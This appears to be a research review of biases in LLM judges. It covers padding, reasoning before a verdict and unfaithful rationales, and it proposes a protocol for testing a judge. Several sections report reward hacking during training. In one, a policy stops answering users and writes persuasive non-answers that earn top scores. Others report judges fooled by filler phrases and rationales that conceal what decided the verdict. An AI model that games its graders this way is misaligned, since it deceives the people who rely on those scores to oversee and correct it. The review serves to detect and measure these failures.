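A judge that values careful reasoning may also favor text that merely resembles it. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) compared two models trained to reason, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller version built on Llama 3.3, with three ordinary models. Some of the models tended to choose the last answer. On one set of human preferences, DeepSeek-R1 was right 85% of the time when the better answer came second and 60% when it came first.

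Wang and colleagues suspected that the models treated the earlier text as reasoning and the later text as a conclusion. To test this, they placed the words "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers. The phrase adds nothing to either answer, but it made the DeepSeek models favour the second one more. The effect also appeared in DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a dedicated reasoning model, so the judge's own reasoning can't be the whole cause. They suggest that the DeepSeek models share training data that leads them to give such phrases weight. Because the phrase was outside the answers, the experiment doesn't show whether a model could raise its score by using such phrases in its answer.

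The same study has more encouraging evidence about irrelevant text. When the researchers added an unrelated sentence to the better answer, such as one saying it would "go hiking this weekend", judges chose that answer less often. The table shows the largest effects, which came from one of the four preference datasets, and pairs each reasoning model with the most similar ordinary model.

| Ordinary model | Change in accuracy | Related reasoning model | Change in accuracy |
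|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | −30 points | DeepSeek-R1 | −12 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −20 points | R1 version of Llama 3.3 70B | −4 points |

The reasoning models were less easily distracted. But the distracting sentence made judges rate an answer lower, whereas filler works by making them rate it higher. Ignoring a remark about hiking is also much easier than recognising that a fluent sentence about road safety adds nothing.

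### Which kinds of reasoning help

Reasoning seems to help most when it produces a result that filler can't change. A judge that works out a sum has a reason to reject a wrong answer, however much text surrounds it. Thinking mode gave Jayarao and colleagues' 4B judge its largest gains in mathematics, coding and the difficult instruction-following pairs. Requiring quotations works similarly, because the judge must find specific words to support each point.

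The judge also has to apply the result to the answer it is grading. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, step-by-step reasoning made one small judge accept more empty answers, perhaps because it was grading its own solution instead. Moon and colleagues' judge had test cases but could still misjudge what the program would do with them. A check therefore protects the verdict only if the judge, or preferably a separate program, carries it out.

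Open criteria can have the opposite effect. They don't specify how much an answer must contain to be "complete", and a padded answer gives the judge more sentences to cite. Adding "conciseness" to the list might not offset this, because in Feuer and colleagues' study the overall verdict followed completeness closely and conciseness hardly at all. Padding that raised completeness from 3 to 4 and lowered conciseness from 4 to 3 would leave the total unchanged but could still improve the verdict. In pointwise judging, the loss of spread described earlier could also hide any doubt the judge had about calling the answer "thorough".

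The prompting methods Soumik tried didn't consistently reduce the preference for length, but some made judges agree more with people. Asking Claude Sonnet 4 for an explicit step-by-step analysis raised its agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench by 7.3 points. Combining that analysis with a rubric and with judging each pair in both orders raised it by 11.5 points. Even the baseline prompt asked for some reasoning, so this was also a comparison between less reasoning and more.

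The effect of explaining before scoring is largely unknown for the newest judges. The five 2026 models that Lukassen and colleagues tested all explained themselves before the verdict, and all of them counted padding against the better answer. Without a score-only run of the same models, we can't tell whether explaining first led them to penalize padding or whether they already did so because of their training.

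## What happens when models are trained on the scores of reasoning judges

The experiments so far tested judges on answers collected or altered in advance. In training, the answers change because the model being trained, called the policy, learns to write more of whatever the judge scores highly. Suppose a judge is right about 99% of the answers in a benchmark, and all its mistakes come from overrating one rare kind of answer. If the policy learns to write only that kind, the 99% figure no longer applies to the answers the judge is grading.

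### Why a benchmark can miss what training finds

A weakness can grow only if the policy sometimes writes the kind of answer that exploits it and the judge then rewards that answer. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, express this as a product:

$$\text{undeserved rewards per training step} = N \times p \times f$$

$N$ is the number of answers the policy writes per step, $p$ is the share of them that use a given exploit, and $f$ is the share of those that the judge wrongly accepts. With 256 answers per step, an exploit that the judge accepts 90% of the time but the policy uses only once in 1,000 answers is rewarded about 0.2 times per step. An exploit that the judge accepts only 60% of the time but the policy uses once in 50 answers is rewarded about 3 times. A benchmark can estimate $f$, but $p$ depends on the policy.

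Lyu and colleagues trained a small policy on mathematics problems with judges that accepted various kinds of worthless answers. The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the main runs. The kind of answer it exploited first had the highest product in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. On hard problems, the policy exploited a judge that was 97.9% accurate on a fixed test in all three runs, but exploited a judge that was 93.3% accurate in only one.

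The policy exploited judges only when the problems were hard. The algorithm adjusts each answer's reward according to the rewards for other answers to the same question. If only one of eight answers earns a reward, its adjusted reward is about 2.5, but if six do, each gets about 0.5. Training therefore reinforces an accepted non-answer most strongly when the policy can rarely solve the problem. Lyu and colleagues had first trained the policy to write worthless answers occasionally, which the original model almost never did, so these runs show how exploitation spreads rather than how often it starts.

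### Judges trained to imitate a larger judge

Open-ended questions have no answer key, so researchers need another way to tell whether a policy is improving or only getting higher scores from its judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, March 2026) used a large reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, as a reference judge. The design follows *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which compared the score a policy was trained to raise with the score from a separate "gold" model.

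The reference judge scored answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers, from Meta and Yale, trained smaller Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 of its scores. Some judges learned to write only the score. Others learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning traces as well, and then practised with reinforcement learning. If the reference score was $s$ and the judge gave $\hat{s}$, its reward was

$$1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

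so a judge that was three points off still earned 0.89. Nothing in this formula depends on the quality of the reasoning.

Liu and colleagues then trained three policies (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B) on the judges' scores for up to 1,200 steps. Every policy trained on a score-only judge ended with high scores from its own judge, usually the maximum of 9, and falling scores from the reference judge. A larger judge delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14B judge didn't prevent the fall, with or without a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

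Policies trained on the 4B and 8B reasoning judges scored well with both their own judge and the reference judge. The reference scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Policies trained on the smallest reasoning judge, at 1.7B, got worse according to the reference judge, though by less than those trained on a score-only judge of the same size.

### A top score for not doing the task

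Liu and colleagues read the answers from the Llama policy trained on the 4B reasoning judge and found that it had stopped doing what users asked. In the 100 examples they inspected, it consistently wrote text that persuaded judges its non-answer was the right response. The late jump in scores probably came from discovering this strategy. Without reading the answers, one would take the scores as strong evidence that reasoning protects a judge.

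The judges' instructions already said to give very low scores to answers designed to win high ones. Further changes aimed at this particular strategy didn't help. In one published case, the reference judge repeated the answer's argument in its own favor, wrote "There's no adversarial content" and gave the answer a 9.

The strategy also worked on a judge that had played no part in training. Arena-Hard-V2 uses GPT-4.1 to compare each model's answers with a baseline model's. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and ahead of Gemini 2.5 (85.2%), but only 39.1% on hard technical questions. A second Llama policy, trained on a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, learned another way to mislead judges and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical questions. All these figures include style control, which doesn't adjust for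 misleading content. The other two policies trained on the pointwise judges did not score comparably on the benchmark.

The first Llama policy's text replaced the answer altogether, whereas padding leaves a good answer inside the filler. The result is closer to the collapsed training run that Zhao and colleagues reported, except that this time the judge reasoned at length before it scored. The reference judge's rationale may have been faithful, since its score could have followed from the reasons it wrote, but it had taken those reasons from the answer it was supposed to assess.

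### Similar agreement, opposite results

Liu and colleagues varied the judges to find out why the reasoning judges did so well with the reference judge. The agreement column gives Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied by 100, between each judge and the reference judge on a fixed set of answers. A value of 100 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies' final scores from the reference judge |
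|---|---|---|
| 14B, score-only | 87.82 | Low |
| 14B, score-only, with rubrics from the reference judge | 89.72 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, trained without the reference judge's traces | 85.10 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, trained without the traces | 85.99 | Low |
| 8B, low reasoning effort (about 43 tokens) | 79.88 | Low |
| 8B, medium effort (about 200 tokens) | 85.99 | Better than low effort, worse than high |
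| 4B, reasoning, trained with the traces | 85.94 | High |
| 8B, high effort (about 982 tokens), trained with the traces | 89.34 | High |

Judges' agreement on fixed answers poorly predicted what happened when policies were trained on their scores. The score-only judge with rubrics had the highest agreement, but the policies trained on its scores still ended up exploiting it. The two 4B reasoning judges differed in agreement by less than one point, yet the reference judge rated the policies trained on their scores very differently.

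More reasoning improved agreement and led to higher reference scores. The low-effort judge's 43 tokens are about the length of the brief rationale that many judging prompts ask for, so the success of the 982-token judge is weak evidence about those prompts. The comparison is imperfect because the low-effort judge also trained on fewer examples, about 125,000.

The traces seem to have been essential. One explanation is that they taught the smaller judges which answers the reference judge scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. A policy that learned to get high scores from such a judge would also get them from the reference judge. A policy trained on a score-only judge would instead exploit weaknesses specific to that judge, and the reference judge would give it lower scores. If so, reasoning made the small judges match the reference judge more closely without making either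 better at recognising substance. Nobody rated the policies' answers independently, so the study doesn't show which judges produced the more useful policy at its best.

### When the reference judge doesn't reason

The closest thing to a replication gave a largely opposite result. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using Qwen3 judges that chose between two stories either after reasoning or without it. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size on a fixed set of stories. But training with the choice-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings, according to a reference judge. On average, policies trained with choice-only judges peaked 126 Elo points higher, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about two thirds of direct comparisons.

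This reference judge was a score-only model trained on Reddit votes. In both studies, the judges that worked the same way as the reference judge usually did better. Because Raychev and colleagues' reference judge gave no reasoning for the smaller judges to copy, they trained the reasoning judges by rewarding correct verdicts. Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges also failed when trained without the reference judge's reasoning traces. The two studies may therefore conflict less than their main results suggest.

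Raychev and colleagues caution that their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. When another model compared the policies' best stories in two of the settings, it preferred those from policies trained on score-only judges about half the time (42 of 80 cases). Highly rated stories could also be repetitive. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy trained on a score-only judge had the same opening line.

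They also tested one reasoning judge at several stages of its own training. A version with 79.2% benchmark accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

### Training on questions with known answers

In mathematics, researchers can check the policy's answers, so they don't need a reference judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a policy related to Gemini 2.5 Flash on the verdicts of a smaller judge that reasoned before deciding. The reward for each solution was the average of eight votes by the judge. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6%, then fell while the rewards kept rising. The judge itself never changed, but its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, because the policy had learned to write solutions that drew less scrutiny.

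When Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than fifty words, the policy exploited the judge faster. Reasoning, or at least allowing longer replies, slowed the exploitation but didn't stop it.

Adding a critic helped more. Kenton and colleagues also trained the same model to argue that each solution was wrong, and the judge read this criticism before voting. Peak accuracy rose to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a policy rewarded directly for correct answers, and the peak lasted much longer. But without a word limit, the critic's arguments grew in length and won on almost every problem. The researchers attribute this to the judge's verbosity bias, and they limited the critic to 150 words or fewer. Even a judge that reasoned through mathematics could therefore be swayed by the length of an argument about a solution.

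*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) used judges that answered yes or no without reasoning. Training a small policy against one 3-billion-parameter judge raised the share of its answers that the judge accepted from 57% to 91%, but lowered the share that were correct from 33% to 25%. Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, average accuracy never rose by more than 4 points. Rewarding the larger policy directly for correct answers raised its accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judges were limiting its improvement. More capable judges were harder to fool, but the policies exploited them too.

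What the judge reasons about may matter more than whether it reasons. In Zhou (2026), *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a model trained on its own verdicts about its answers to school arithmetic problems. The share of answers it passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Zhou then tried different judging prompts on a sample of the trained model's answers. With the ordinary prompt, the judge accepted about 89% of the wrong answers. It still accepted 71.9% when told to recompute the answer, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the one under review.

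A judge told to recompute an answer can let that answer guide its calculation. Committing to its own result first makes this harder. For the training reward, Zhou also used a stricter version in which the judge solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer. This judge accepted none of the roughly 380 wrong answers checked during training. The method needs a judge that can solve the problem, and on coding tasks it made the smallest judge overrate programs more. It also needs an answer that the judge can compare with its own. Many different stories could be good responses to the same prompt, so a mismatch with the judge's story would not show that a response is bad.

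### Rewarding the judge's reasons

For open-ended questions, several groups have instead tried to train judges to give better reasons, because a reward for correct verdicts alone ignores the reasoning behind them. Results from Lai and colleagues suggest that this matters even when judges are about equally accurate. Two judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, chose the better answer 74.7% and 74.1% of the time on the HelpSteer3 benchmark. But 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with a rationale that missed the decisive reason, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. When the researchers trained the same policy with each judge, the policy kept improving with Qwen3-14B but collapsed with RRM-32B.

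Their training method, R-Align, rewards a judge only if the verdict is correct and a second model finds that the rationale captures the main point of a reference rationale. Wang and colleagues, who compared o3's reasons with those of human experts, use a graded version:

$$\text{reward} = \text{match with the experts' reasons} \times \text{verdict correct (1 or 0)}$$

Suppose the experts gave four reasons and the judge lists three, of which the first and third match. The match score adds the precision at each matching reason, 1/1 and 2/3, and divides by four, giving 0.42. The judge receives this score if its verdict is correct and zero if it is wrong. This favours putting the important reasons first, but extra reasons at the end don't lower the score and may produce another match, so the formula doesn't discourage the judge from padding its rationale.

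*Judging the Justification* describes a third method, which scores whether a rationale is sound, covers the important points and supports the verdict. With these scores, the judge can learn to prefer better-argued verdicts even when every sampled verdict is correct.

These methods improve judges' reasons. Wang and colleagues' judge recovered 25% of experts' points before this training, 21% after training on verdicts alone, and 37% after training that rewarded both verdicts and reasons. On creative writing, which it hadn't trained on, the judge improved only from 24% to 25%. In Lai and colleagues' experiment, verdict-only training raised the 14B judge's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised the share of correct verdicts with the wrong reason from 40.0% to 46.9%. R-Align raised accuracy to 76.3% and cut that share to 29.2%.

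Better reasons may still not reflect how the judge decided, and these rewards don't measure whether they do. A judge that chose by length but gave an expert's reasons would receive the full reward whenever the longer answer was better.

Both groups also trained policies on their judges. Across the judges that Lai and colleagues compared, policy performance correlated strongly with the share of verdicts that had both the right choice and the right reason (0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark), but much less with accuracy alone (0.22 to 0.38). However, LLM judges scored some of the benchmarks used to measure policy performance, and the gains were concentrated on those benchmarks. The table compares the original policy with policies trained on two versions of the 14B judge.

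| Benchmark | Original policy | Judge rewarded for verdicts | Judge rewarded for verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench (scored by an LLM judge) | 72.8 | 88.1 | 92.6 |
| Arena-Hard-V2 (scored by an LLM judge) | 26.5 | 55.9 | 60.2 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 67.6 | 64.8 | 67.2 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 60.9 | 57.1 | 60.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.8 | 50.1 | 49.4 |

Rewarding the judge's reasons mostly prevented the losses in mathematics and science that came with verdict-only training, but it didn't make the policy better than the original on any of the three benchmarks with checkable answers. Wang and colleagues measured their policies only on Arena-Hard-V2, where rewarding the judge's reasons raised the creative-writing score from 62.0% to 69.1%. The Llama policy that had stopped doing its task scored 89.6% on the same part.

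## How to test one judge for both problems

Judges differ so much in how they treat filler that a published result for one model is a poor guide to another. Most of the studies above measured either the effect of filler or the faithfulness of the rationale, but not both. Someone who uses a judge can measure the two together with a few hundred pairs of answers.

### Four versions of an answer, four formats

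The test starts with 200 questions, each with two answers of similar quality. One answer in each pair, chosen at random, is the target, and the other, its rival, stays unchanged. The tester then prepares four versions of the target.

| Version | How to make it | Effect on a good judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Leave it alone | Baseline |
| Padded | Add sentences that restate the answer or add nothing relevant | None, or slightly against the target |
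| Emptied | Replace the content with vague phrases of the same length | Strongly against the target |
| Extended | Add correct, relevant information | In favour of the target |

The padded and extended versions should be about equally long, so that a judge responding only to length would treat them alike. The target should be chosen at random because a reward for padding can change the verdict only if the target was losing or tied, and a penalty only if it was winning or tied. For this reason, Lukassen and colleagues recommend placing a cue on both answers, or wherever it can do harm.

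The judge compares each version with the rival in four formats: score-only, score-first, reasoning-first and evidence-locked. Each time, it chooses one or declares a tie. The first three prompts should differ only in the closing instruction. If the model has a thinking mode, it should be switched off, because otherwise even the score-only judge reasons before its verdict.

Evidence locking splits judging into two calls. In the strict version that *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (Singh, 2026) tests, the first call lists the strengths, errors and evidence in both answers without naming a winner, and the second call receives only those notes. Compared with listing the evidence and giving a verdict in a single call, the strict lock lowered agreement with human preferences by 4.3 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.6 points for GPT-5. People may favour filler themselves, so agreement could fall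 because a judge stopped rewarding it. But locking also made the judges less stable when the answers swapped places, which the human raters' preferences can't explain. Claude changed 18.9% of its verdicts, compared with 10.9% under ordinary judging. Singh didn't test padding, so it is unclear whether the strict lock resists filler well enough to make up for these losses.

Running every comparison in both orders shows when a judge contradicts itself by choosing the same position each time. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), Zarei, Chang and colleagues had four judges choose between summaries of equal length, with no option to declare a tie. The judges chose the same position in both orders in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. A simple rule is to count an answer as the winner only if it wins in both orders,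 and otherwise record a tie.

The last step is to run the original version twice to measure noise. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) points out that this is necessary even with the temperature (the amount of randomness in the model's word choice) set to zero. It also warns that a cache may return the stored output of the first run, which would make the judge look perfectly consistent. Both runs should use the judge's normal temperature, since *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that the temperature setting caused 38% to 100% of the variation between repeated essay scores, depending on the judge. They should also include all the pairs, because noise varies between questions. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's flip rate was 0% on some questions and 46% on one about coding.

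Each format needs 2,000 judgements (200 pairs × 5 runs × 2 orders), so the four formats need 8,000. The lock takes two calls per judgement, which brings the total to 10,000 calls. Lukassen and colleagues paid $0.31 to $7.31 per thousand judgements with short explanations in October 2026, so the whole experiment would cost very roughly $3 to $70.

### Checking that the padding is only padding

A language model can write the padding. In their prompt, Jayarao and colleagues asked for sentences that are "relevant to the topic but semantically redundant" and forbade new information. Models don't always follow such instructions, and a judge is right to reward padding that adds a useful fact.

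Two people should therefore compare each altered answer with its original, in random order and without seeing any verdicts, and say whether either contains relevant information that the other lacks. Mixing the padded and extended versions exposes anyone who answers "no difference" every time, because they will miss all the extensions. When Soumik asked volunteers to compare plain and formatted answers, one chose "Response 1" for all 30 pairs, which was easy to spot because the order was random. The test should exclude any pair in which either reader finds new information in the padding, and start with more than 200 pairs so that enough remain.

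### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A verdict flips when padding moves it towards the target, from a loss to a tie or a win, or from a tie to a win. Padding flips 60 of the 200 verdicts in the score-only format and 44 in the reasoning-first format. The judge saw the same pairs in both formats, so we can check which pairs flipped in one format but not the other.

| | Flips with reasoning first | Doesn't flip with reasoning first | Total |
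|---|---|---|---|
| Flips with score only | 32 | 28 | 60 |
| Doesn't flip with score only | 12 | 128 | 140 |
| Total | 44 | 156 | 200 |

McNemar's test compares two formats on the same pairs by using only the pairs where they disagree. There are 28 + 12 = 40 of these. If the formats were equally vulnerable to padding, the 40 pairs should split about evenly between them, and the test measures how far the split is from even:

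$$z = \frac{28 - 12}{\sqrt{28 + 12}} = \frac{16}{\sqrt{40}} \approx 2.5$$

A split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. The flip rate fell from 30% to 22%, and the 95% interval for the reduction is about 2 to 14 percentage points. Reasoning seems to have helped, but the benefit could be small.

The next step is to subtract the noise, meaning the verdicts that move towards the target when the original comparison is simply repeated. If the repeat moves 8 verdicts in each format, the net effects are 52 for score-only and 36 for reasoning-first, and the gap is still 16. But if it moves 20 in the score-only format and 4 in the reasoning-first format, both net effects are 40. Reasoning would then have made the judge steadier but no more resistant to filler. When the noise differs like this, McNemar's test on the raw flips is misleading. A better test is to calculate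 the difference between the net effects, then randomly swap the two format labels within each pair thousands of times and count how often the difference is at least as large.

Subtracting the noise is slightly conservative. Lukassen and colleagues show this for a judge that must choose one of two answers. If a cue changes a share $q$ of verdicts and chance independently changes a share $r$, some verdicts change twice and end up where they started, so the subtraction gives

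$$q(1-r) + (1-q)r - r = q(1-2r)$$

With $q = 0.20$ and $r = 0.10$, the estimate is 0.16 instead of 0.20.

If padding flips 58 verdicts in the score-first format, the instruction to explain made little difference by itself, and the improvement probably came from reasoning before the verdict. If padding flips 45, the improvement probably came from the wording of the prompt.

The next step is to read the rationales for the 44 reasoning-first flips. If 6 of them mention length as a reason, the acknowledgment rate is 14%, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 27%. About 8 of the 44 flips may have been noise, with no effect of padding to acknowledge, but excluding them raises the rate only to 17% (6 of 36). In this example, reasoning has reduced the reward for filler, but the rationales rarely acknowledge the reward that remains.

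A real test could easily turn out differently. On Soumik's 50 expanded pairs, asking for step-by-step analysis didn't reduce any of the five judges' preference for the longer answer. GPT-4o's score changed the most, rising from −0.04 to +0.26. One possible reason is that judges asked for more analysis declare fewer ties, so they more often have to choose a winner when the only difference is filler. Claude Sonnet 4's ties on MT-Bench fell from 98 to 14 out of 400 when it had to analyse the answers step by step.

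### How to read the results

| Effect of padding | Effect of extension | Flips whose rationale mentions length | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little beyond noise | Helps the target | Not applicable | The judge resists filler. The test can't show whether its rationales are faithful. |
| Helps the target | Helps the target | Most | The judge rewards filler, and a reader can see it. |
| Helps the target | Helps the target | Few | The judge rewards filler, and its rationales conceal this. |
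| Hurts the target | Helps the target | Any | The judge penalises filler but values content. |
| Hurts the target | Hurts the target | Any | The judge penalises length, even when it is useful. |
| Little beyond noise | Little beyond noise | Not applicable | The judge can't distinguish the versions, or declares too many ties. |

The emptied version is a separate check on all of these. It is as long as the original, so if the judge rates the two equally, it is responding to fluency and not to length or content.

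If padding didn't influence a verdict, a rationale that gives length as a reason for it is wrong. Mentioning length therefore doesn't make a rationale faithful when padding has little effect, although Marioriyad and colleagues describe a faithful judge as one whose verdicts rarely shift and whose rationales often acknowledge the cue. A remark such as "the second answer is longer but adds nothing" is different, because it reports that the judge detected the padding and discounted it. To test whether detecting the padding affected the verdict, one can delete the remark and everything after it, then make the judge give a verdict. If the verdict now favours the padded answer, the remark was probably keeping the judge from rewarding the padding.

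### When the verdict moves but the rationale doesn't say why

In the worked example, filler still changes verdicts, but few rationales mention length. The filler may have changed the verdicts directly or by influencing the rationales.

Swapping rationales can separate these. For each of the 44 flips, the tester shows the judge the padded answer, its rival and the rationale the judge wrote for the original comparison, and asks only for a verdict. The tester first removes any sentence in the rationale that names a winner, since the judge might otherwise copy it. Padding suits this test because it leaves the answer's content unchanged, so the old rationale is still as accurate as it was and gives the judge no new error to object to, whereas an inserted false criticism would.

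If 36 of the 44 verdicts return to what they were before the padding, the filler changed verdicts mainly by changing the rationale. Better instructions for writing the rationale, such as requiring a quotation for every merit, might help. If only 5 return, the rationale has little effect on the verdicts, and improving it would be pointless. A control run gives the judge its own rationale for the padded comparison, trimmed in the same way. Most of the verdicts should stay flipped. If they don't, the trimming itself has changed them.

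Comparing rationales is also useful for pairs whose verdict stayed the same. Tapwal and colleagues found that padding changed the wording of explanations even when it didn't change the verdict, though less with evidence locking than in the direct format. If "brief" often becomes "thorough" while the verdict stays the same, filler is influencing how the judge describes the answer and may determine the verdict in closer comparisons.

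### Ties and model versions

A tie is the right verdict for two equivalent answers, but it can also hide a judge's weaknesses. Zarei and colleagues count a judge as consistent if it picks the same winner in both orders or declares a tie in both. Let $C$ be the number of consistent winners, $T$ the number of consistent ties and $N$ the number of pairs:

$$\text{order consistency} = \frac{C + T}{N}, \qquad \text{winner coverage} = \frac{C}{N}$$

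A judge that always declares a tie has perfect order consistency, and padding would never flip its verdicts, but it has no winner coverage. The results should therefore include the number of ties for each version and format, and the interpretation of a tie should depend on the pair. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* interprets ties as successful resistance when two answers have the same content, but as lost resolution when one is moderately better. The extended answers make such losses visible.

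Pointwise scores can also hide the effect of padding. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 gave two answers the same score in 67% of pairs, but almost always preferred one when it compared them directly. Padding might therefore leave an answer's score at 8 out of 10 but help it win more direct comparisons. You can test a pointwise judge for this effect by averaging several scores or using the probability it gives each possible score.

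The results also apply only to the model version tested. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had older and newer versions of three models score the same research proposals. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals selected as the top 30% changed. The amount of noise can also differ between versions. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that one of two successive versions of Claude Sonnet changed 5.16% of its verdicts on repetition, while the other changed 14.71%.

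The model behind an undated name can change, so it is best to test and use a dated version if the supplier offers one. In spring 2026, *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) found dated names for OpenAI's models but not for Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Who Drifted* (2026) suggests regularly rescoring a fixed set of answers with human labels, because only a change in the judge can move those scores. The padding experiment supplies a suitable set. Running 50 pairs in one format, plain and padded and in both orders, takes 200 calls, which is enough to notice a large change but not a small one.

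### Who should read the rationales

Someone has to decide whether each rationale acknowledges the padding. A phrase such as "more thorough" doesn't, because it describes filler as a merit when the human check has established that the padding added nothing. Readers can sort the rationales into those that give length as a reason, those that praise the filler as detail, and those that don't refer to the padding at all.

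A language model could do this more cheaply, but asking it in general terms whether an explanation is right seems to work poorly. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three LLM judges were asked whether explanations of why a system had denied a request gave the correct reasons. They rated 84% to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5, and their ratings barely distinguished faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. One of the judges did much better on a more concrete question. It could usually tell whether changing the facts named in the explanation would get the request allowed.

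In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) tested how well LLM judges find broken and missing steps in reasoning. They took 450 mathematical solutions in which people had marked every step as correct, and had a model rewrite one step so that it no longer followed from the earlier ones. In an easier task, the judge saw the solution up to that step and decided whether the step followed. In a harder one, it saw the whole solution and had to find the broken step. The judges also did both tasks on the unaltered solutions, which shows how often they raised false alarms.

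| Judge | Broken step caught when pointed out | Sound step flagged | Broken step located in full solution | Sound solution flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

The false alarms would be a serious problem in practice. Given a full solution with a broken step, o4-mini reported an error somewhere 94.2% of the time. If it checked 100 rationales at the same level of accuracy, and 20 of them contained a broken step, it would flag about 19 of those 20 but also about 32 of the 80 sound ones. Nearly two thirds of its warnings would be wrong.

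The judges were also poor at noticing missing steps. Mittal and Arike deleted between 10% and 70% of the steps from the middle part of each solution and asked the judges for a completeness score from 0 to 4. Even with 70% of those steps gone, the judges' average scores were between 2.9 and 3.3. The reference score was 2.2, although it came from GPT-4.1, not people, and GPT-4.1 had seen the deleted steps. The judges' scores correlated only weakly with the reference scores (0.33 at best).

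This matters because a rationale that doesn't disclose an influence is missing a step. For example, it may go from "both answers are correct" to "the first is better" without mentioning that length affected the verdict. Judges' rationales may be harder to check than these solutions, since most are prose and o4-mini missed more errors in steps with few mathematical symbols. The three models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. But even a perfect score on *C2-Faith* would show only that a model can recognise sound and complete reasoning, and a judge can write such reasoning for a verdict it based on length.

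Rationales from the padding experiment are easier to classify because the experimenter already knows what changed the verdict. The reader only has to decide whether the rationale gives length, or the added text, as a reason for the verdict. A language model other than the judge can do a first sort, but people should check the cases that determine the acknowledgment rate. In the worked example, two people could read all 44 rationales in an hour or two, with some from pairs that didn't flip mixed in so that the readers don't know which are which. Where the two readers disagree, the experimenter should report the rate under both readings. Young recommends giving such a range because the rate can depend heavily on the classifier.
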